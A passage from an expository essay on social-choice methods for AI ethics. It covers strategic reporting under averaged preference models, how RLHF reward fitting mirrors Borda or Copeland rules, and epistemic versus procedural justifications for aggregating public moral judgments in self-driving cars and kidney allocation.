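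However, proportional influence is a demanding standard. If these two groups voted on each case, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging gives the minority more influence than voting would.

The advantage disappears if the groups report strategically. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true preferences. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a pair of definite reports that neither group would gain by changing alone. For a 30 percent minority, such an equilibrium exists if the angle between the groups is below about 155 degrees. Beyond that, one group always has a reason to change its report.

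Feffer and colleagues chose identical groups to make the mechanism visible, not to describe real groups. Their result also depends on the vectors having equal lengths. In the 2018 system lengths vary, and a 30 percent minority with vectors at right angles to the majority's would win half the disputes if its vectors were 7/3 as long. The strategic result has little bearing on the existing Moral Machine data, because the website was built to study how people judge, and visitors had little reason to exaggerate when answering its randomly generated dilemmas. It is more worrying for a future system whose voters know that their answers will control real cars.

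### Other ways to combine the models

Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. The 2024 paper by Conitzer and colleagues gives the example of a person who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, while two others rate it 6. By reporting 0, the first person pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to the rating they want, but the median stays at 6. With weight vectors, taking the median of each weight separately leaves no individual a reason to lie, although a coordinated group may still gain. But in the two-group model, the majority wins every dispute under this method, even when everyone is honest.

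If one person is drawn at random for each dispute and that person's preferences decide it, a 30 percent minority gets its way in about 30 percent of disputes, and nobody gains by lying. The usual objection is that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. The objection seems serious for self-driving cars, because a single draw could let someone with very unusual views make a fatal decision, and identical crashes could end differently. Being proportional over thousands of cases also does little for the people in any one crash.

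Noothigattu and colleagues suggested summarising the population as a mixture of several models, which could represent the two voters at +1 separately from the one at −3. However, their theorem would no longer apply, so the designers would again have to choose a voting rule and find a fast way to compute its result.

When there are few voters and no emergency, a system can skip the summary. The food-donation system at 412 Food Rescue polls each participant's model when a donation arrives, and each model ranks hundreds of possible recipients. Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rule would best tolerate errors in these predicted rankings. They proved that if two alternatives are far enough apart in true Borda score, the chance that Borda count ranks them in the wrong order falls exponentially with the number of voters. Rules that follow pairwise majorities, such as Copeland and ranked pairs,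 have no such guarantee. The proof assumes that each model errs independently, so the guarantee does not apply if all the models lack the same important feature.

Feffer and colleagues also recommend deliberation, in which people discuss their disagreements before or alongside a vote. It is the only one of these options that might change preferences rather than just combine them, and it could correct the hasty or uninformed answers that every formula uses unchanged. Deliberation is feasible for a few dozen people who share a food-donation network, but hard to imagine for 1.3 million website visitors.

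### From cars to language models

The same problem arises on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, usually the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney study, that scores each response. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. RLHF normally pools everyone's comparisons into one model and treats disagreement as noise around a shared preference, whereas the 2018 system modeled each person separately.

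Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should make this hidden aggregation explicit. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and developers combine the rankings with a chosen voting rule before training the reward model. A more radical version applies the 2017 idea of voting models to text. Whenever a user asks something, the system generates many candidate responses and uses models of a representative group of people to simulate their votes on them.

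Later work has clarified how standard RLHF handles disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that, with unlimited data and no constraints on the responses' scores, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses exactly as Borda count would. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate against the others equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores rank responses by their actual average win rates, as Borda count does. If developers first replace each split opinion with the majority's choice, as many do, the ranking matches Copeland's method instead.

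RLHF therefore inherits Borda's weakness for near-duplicates. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. Now suppose there is also Y′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below it. X averages 1.2 points, from the 60 percent who put it first, while Y averages 1.4, because it also beats Y′ on every ballot. Y wins although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but someone must decide how to measure similarity.

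Reward models have to generalise to new responses, so they cannot score each response independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can rank *b* above *a* even if everyone prefers *a*. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may rank a unanimous pair wrongly. Averaging separate models for each voter, as in the 2018 system, cannot fail in this way, because if every voter's weights favour *a*, so does their average. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a fitting algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard linear model.

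Pooling comparisons also discards information about how much people care. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Let *k* measure how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about *k*/2 when *k* is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do as well as possible head to head against any rival, achieves this limit. RLHF has a distortion of at least about *k*, which can grow exponentially with *k* if the trained model must stay close to the original, as is usually required. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

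Developers can also change the voting rule without collecting new data. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) showed in *Differential Voting* that the loss function, the formula that penalises a reward model's errors during fitting, determines which voting rule the training imitates, and they designed losses for rules other than Borda. Another approach keeps several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the split in the population's preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that a chatbot can then present several answers side by side or follow the model that best matches the user's stated preference. A car with failed brakes cannot do this because it can take only one course.

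## Can an aggregate of judgments justify a decision?

Whatever the car does, it will go against the judgment of some of the people whose answers it uses. Its designers could defend the decision to those people in two ways. They could argue that the aggregate is evidence of what is morally right (an epistemic defence), or that it is a fair way to settle a disagreement, regardless of which answer is right (a procedural defence).

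Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes between treating conflicting opinions as evidence and seeking a fair compromise. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski on a joint holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, neither is mistaken, and they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because it isn't obvious which approach to use. Emma and Fred would both like to keep taking vacations, but Emma thinks they are obliged to give the money to charity and Fred thinks they are not. Robinson assumes that one of them is right, yet a fair compromise might still be the best way for them to decide.

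The two treatments can produce different decisions from the same answers. Suppose 60 percent of people judge an act slightly better than the alternative and 40 percent judge it a grave wrong. A majority vote approves the act. An epistemic method might instead maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the act's moral value under each view multiplied by the probability that the view is correct. If the shares of people serve as probabilities, and the act's value relative to the alternative is +1 under the first view and −10 under the second, the total is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the method rejects the act.

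The 2018 system averages weight vectors, which uses the same arithmetic and gives every visitor's view equal probability. But its weights partly measure how consistently people chose, which is a poor substitute for how serious they thought a wrong would be. Robinson classifies the system as a compromise.

### The aggregate as evidence

In their 2017 proposal, Conitzer and colleagues briefly answered critics who had suggested that a machine trained on human judgments could never be morally better than humans. They argued that an aggregate might be better than any individual, because mistakes peculiar to individuals are "washed out in the aggregate". They added that a trained model's judgments can differ from some of those it was trained on, and that the model might reveal general principles people hadn't noticed.

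The Condorcet jury theorem states conditions under which individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability of choosing it. If that probability is above ½, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each voter is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each voter is right 40 percent of the time.

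With 1.3 million independent voters, the majority would be right about 99 percent of the time if *p*, each voter's chance of being right, were 50.1 percent, but only about 1 percent of the time if *p* were 49.9 percent. A larger crowd therefore makes the majority more likely to be right if *p* is above 50 percent and more likely to be wrong if it is below, and we can't tell which is the case from the size of the crowd.

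Shared bias does not cancel out either. Suppose an irrelevant detail misleads people in one dilemma out of five, so that each person is right only 40 percent of the time in those cases and 65 percent of the time in the rest. Each person is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority of 101 is now right only about 80 percent of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise this figure, because a larger crowd is more reliably wrong about the misleading cases.

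Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, note that weaker versions of the theorem relax these assumptions, but that anyone using them would have to show that the weaker assumptions hold for the AI system in question. This is difficult because nobody can measure how often people are right about moral questions without already knowing the answers. Robinson suspects that a vote on moral theories would produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics. The comparison is most worrying for unfamiliar cases such as programmed crashes, because people have had far less practice with them than with questions such as whether to repay a stranger's trust.

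Steingrüber and Baum raise two further problems. The theorem applies to experts too, so eleven ethicists who were each right 80 percent of the time would do slightly better than the 101 voters at 60 percent, though nobody has shown that ethicists are that reliable. The theorem also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, but doubt about this is a common reason for consulting the public.

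Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that this reasoning is circular. (Steingrüber's co-author is Kevin Baum.) Claiming that crowds give better results requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and anyone with such a standard has already taken an ethical position. This goes a little too far, since people can reasonably trust juries without knowing who is guilty. Still, later evidence sometimes exposes a jury's mistakes, which gives some idea of how often juries are right, whereas moral judgments have no comparable check.

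### The aggregate as a fair procedure

A procedural defence doesn't need the crowd to be right. Noothigattu and colleagues gave an argument for their system that has three premises:

1. Nobody has a formal statement of the true ethical principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries.
2. Where such principles are missing, an "approximation as agreed upon by society" will do. They took this phrase from earlier work on fairness in machine learning.
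3. People's answers to dilemmas, once aggregated, are such an approximation.

The argument is more plausible as a procedural defence, which the phrase "agreed upon by society" suggests, than as an epistemic one, which the word "approximation" suggests.

People who disagree about ethical theory can still agree on many principles. Robinson suggests finding as much agreement as possible, for example on human rights, and using another method only for the remaining disagreements. The designers reply that their system already works roughly this way. The car uses the aggregate only as a last resort, and designers can add ethical principles over time while the aggregate covers the cases those principles leave open. This is a good reply, but a fallback can still have large effects. In the kidney-exchange simulations, using judgments only to break ties still greatly changed some patients' chances of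 a match.

The second premise moves from what people think to what a machine should do. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, criticises researchers who skip this step and use dilemmas as benchmarks to test whether a machine acts ethically. A car that gave the popular answer to every Moral Machine dilemma would match public opinion but could still act unethically.

LaCroix also calls such tests a category mistake, because dilemmas have no right answer by design. Philosophers vary the details of a dilemma to find out what people's intuitions respond to. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 discussion of abortion, and used the contrast between cases to suggest that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. This conclusion explains intuitions about the cases for anyone who shares them, but it doesn't establish what a trolley driver should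 do.

This criticism weakens the epistemic defence more than the procedural one, since people often vote because nobody can prove who is right. LaCroix accepts that someone who denies moral facts could reasonably aim for social acceptability, and objects mainly to researchers who measure acceptability and call it ethics.

Steingrüber and Baum explain why democratic approaches rely on society's view when we are uncertain which moral principles are correct. If we knew the correct principles, their correctness would justify imposing them on people who disagree. Moral uncertainty removes that justification, and democratic approaches try to replace it with a political one, namely that the people affected had a say.

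In their view, the most promising version of this argument concerns coercion. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily buy it elsewhere, but it might if people could no longer shop without the assistant. One remedy is to keep several systems with different values available, and this would work just as well if experts had chosen the values. Experts could also try to justify their choices by maximising expected choiceworthiness, so defenders of democratic approaches have to explain why that would be the wrong kind of justification.

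Crashes are a harder case for the experts. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, point out that people can opt out of a machine whose ethics they reject. A buyer who rejects a car's ethics can choose another, but a pedestrian in its path can't opt out. The case for giving people a say is therefore strongest for those who never chose the machine.

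### Whether survey answers are votes

Aggregating people's answers produces a result despite their disagreement, as an election does. So even if society's agreement would justify a decision, the aggregate might not. The losers of an election usually accept the result because they accept the election, so the third premise depends on whether people's answers to dilemmas resemble votes in the ways that matter for justifying a decision.

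The philosopher Hubert Etienne, in a talk called *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, warned that theories of computational social choice are a "great danger" to democracies. Rigley (2022) gives several of his reasons in a summary of his article of the same name. Moral Machine visitors were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave their first reactions instead of reasoning about what was right. Etienne holds that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". People also normally reason and argue about such questions instead of voting on them. If uninformed judgments were enough to defeat the procedural defence, they would also count against ordinary elections, where many voters are uninformed. But elections usually follow a public campaign in which people can hear objections to their views and change their minds, and the Moral Machine had nothing similar.

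The visitors also didn't know they were voting, since the website was built for research. Someone who fills in a questionnaire has not agreed to let their answers decide who dies in a crash, and people who never saw the website had no chance to take part.

Steingrüber and Baum report a more general objection from Schuster and Kilov that current proposals for democratic alignment, including crowdsourced judgments and RLHF, are not democratic. Steingrüber and Baum think this confuses how norms are put into a machine with who chooses them. Crowdsourcing and RLHF are techniques for putting norms in, and they are compatible with letting either experts or the affected public choose the norms. That is a fair defence of the techniques, but it doesn't make the Moral Machine's data democratic.

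A better reply, which Noothigattu and colleagues also give, is to ask people who know what their answers will be used for, as the food-donation project did. Such a system answers much of both Etienne's objection and the one about participation. However, the participants' authority to speak for everyone else depends on how the organisers chose them.

Etienne's other main worry is responsibility. A machine is not a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility breaks if it makes the decision, and Etienne would leave such decisions to human drivers. Steingrüber and Baum's account of coercion suggests an answer. On their account, the person or organisation that sets a machine's constraints does the coercing, and the machine is only the means. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer stays responsible for what its cars do. But the manufacturer can use a vote as an excuse. Seth Baum lists "abstention"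 among the motives for using social choice in AI, meaning that designers who would rather not work through ethical questions can leave them to society.

### The choices designers cannot hand over

Seth Baum argues that designers cannot abstain, because they must make three kinds of choices before anyone votes. They must decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. A later vote could revise these choices, but someone has to set up that vote too. For example, American women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

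The choice of who has standing, meaning whose views count, can by itself change a machine's behaviour considerably. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and excluding them might bias a system towards older people's attitudes. Future generations can't answer a survey. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13 percent depending on how they were programmed. If a car learned how fast to drive only from its passengers, it might save them time but harm everyone affected by the pollution.

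The designers of the 2018 system made all three choices by giving standing to whoever visited a website, measuring views through forced choices between two outcomes, and averaging the results. Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar bootstrapping problem for any democratic method. Its rules rest on moral assumptions that the method can't justify and that some of the people affected might reasonably reject, such as the assumption that votes should count equally.

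The argument refutes the claim that voting lets designers stay neutral, but it doesn't show that experts should decide instead. As Seth Baum acknowledges, a designer who programs in an ethical theory must also decide whether future generations count.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (K. Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) extends this to the moral reasoning behind each judgment. It separates social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations for and against an option. Its example is a moderation system deciding whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War.

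| Consideration | Censor the photograph | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | For | Against |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | For |
| It is a historical document | Against | For |

If an option is permissible when at least two considerations favour it, the only permissible option is to leave the photograph up. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. The facts are the same in both cases, so the rule for combining the considerations determines which options are morally permissible.

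Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves this work elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than replacing it. In the 2018 system, for example, the preference models are linear, so a large enough advantage on one feature can always outweigh a disadvantage on another. By choosing a linear formula, the designers ruled out absolute prohibitions before any visitor answered, so a visitor who thinks some acts are wrong whatever the numbers can't have that view represented.

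### Correcting people's judgments

Another reply to the complaint about uninformed answers is to correct the answers. Conitzer and colleagues noted that people judge the same dilemma differently when its wording changes. A machine meant to predict human judgments would have to reproduce this effect, but one meant to make coherent moral judgments might need to avoid it. A system could also correct for ignorance, for example by estimating what someone would say if they knew how long each patient was likely to live with a new kidney.

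It is hard to decide what counts as an error. False beliefs about medicine and the effect of question order are fairly clear cases. But suppose people favour parents of young children over childless patients. One critic might call this a bias, and another a reasonable concern for the children. Removing it from the data would mean siding with the first critic, which requires the kind of moral judgment the survey was supposed to supply.

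Correction also affects the two defences differently. The more a system idealises people's views, the stronger the case that its verdicts approach the truth, if the idealisation is sound. But the case that people had a say gets weaker, because they might reject the corrected verdict if asked today. Robinson makes a related point about principles that people would accept under ideal conditions: people can disagree about what those conditions are and how much a hypothetical agreement should count.

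### Reasons for the decision

Conitzer and colleagues wanted interpretable models because, in ethics, it often matters that one can explain why an action is right as well as do it. With a linear model, anyone can read off how much each feature counted, but averaged weights may not reflect any voter's reasons. If half the voters give passengers a weight of +1 and the other half give them −1, the average is 0. The explanation would then be that being a passenger made no difference, although every voter thinks it should.

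Voting directly on reasons causes a different problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three people are deciding whether patient A or patient B should get a kidney. They agree that A should get it if and only if it is true both that A would benefit more and that benefit should decide the matter.

| | A benefits more | Benefit should decide | A gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
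| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's judgments are consistent, but the group's are not, because majorities accept both reasons for giving A the kidney and reject the conclusion that follows from them. If the group votes only on the conclusion, B gets the kidney, and the group can't explain this to A by citing its majority views on the reasons. If it votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion, A gets the kidney, although two of the three people think this is wrong.

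The 2018 system combines elements of both methods, since it collects only conclusions but decides by averaged weights. Its decisions always follow from those weights, so it can't contradict itself in the way the three people do. But most people may still reject a decision, as two of the three voters did in the earlier averaging example.

How much this matters depends on the defence. Citing the vote may be enough for the procedural defence, since nobody expects all the voters in an election to have the same reasons. It is not enough for the epistemic defence, because A can reasonably ask what the evidence was. Allocating a kidney also seems closer to a court case than to an election, and we expect courts to give reasons. Baum and Slavkovik argue that a machine's decisions should be traceable to explicit moral justifications that people can challenge.

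One alternative is to combine arguments instead of answers. Baum and Slavkovik cite the Jiminy Advisor as earlier work on social aggregation. Liao and colleagues proposed it in 2023 as a way for stakeholders to reach moral agreements through norms and argumentation. Such methods generally record which arguments conflict and work out which ones survive the objections to them.

In the kidney case, the arguments show that a medical test would settle the matter, which a system that collects only conclusions cannot detect. Persons 1 and 3 agree that benefit should decide and differ only about whether A would benefit more, which is a medical question. If tests show that A would, person 3 changes sides and A wins by two votes to one. If they show that A would not, person 1 changes sides and everyone rejects A's claim.

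But no test can settle the disagreement between persons 1 and 2 about whether benefit should be the deciding factor. If neither can rebut the other's argument, an argument-based system needs a rule about whose argument takes priority, and someone has to choose that rule.
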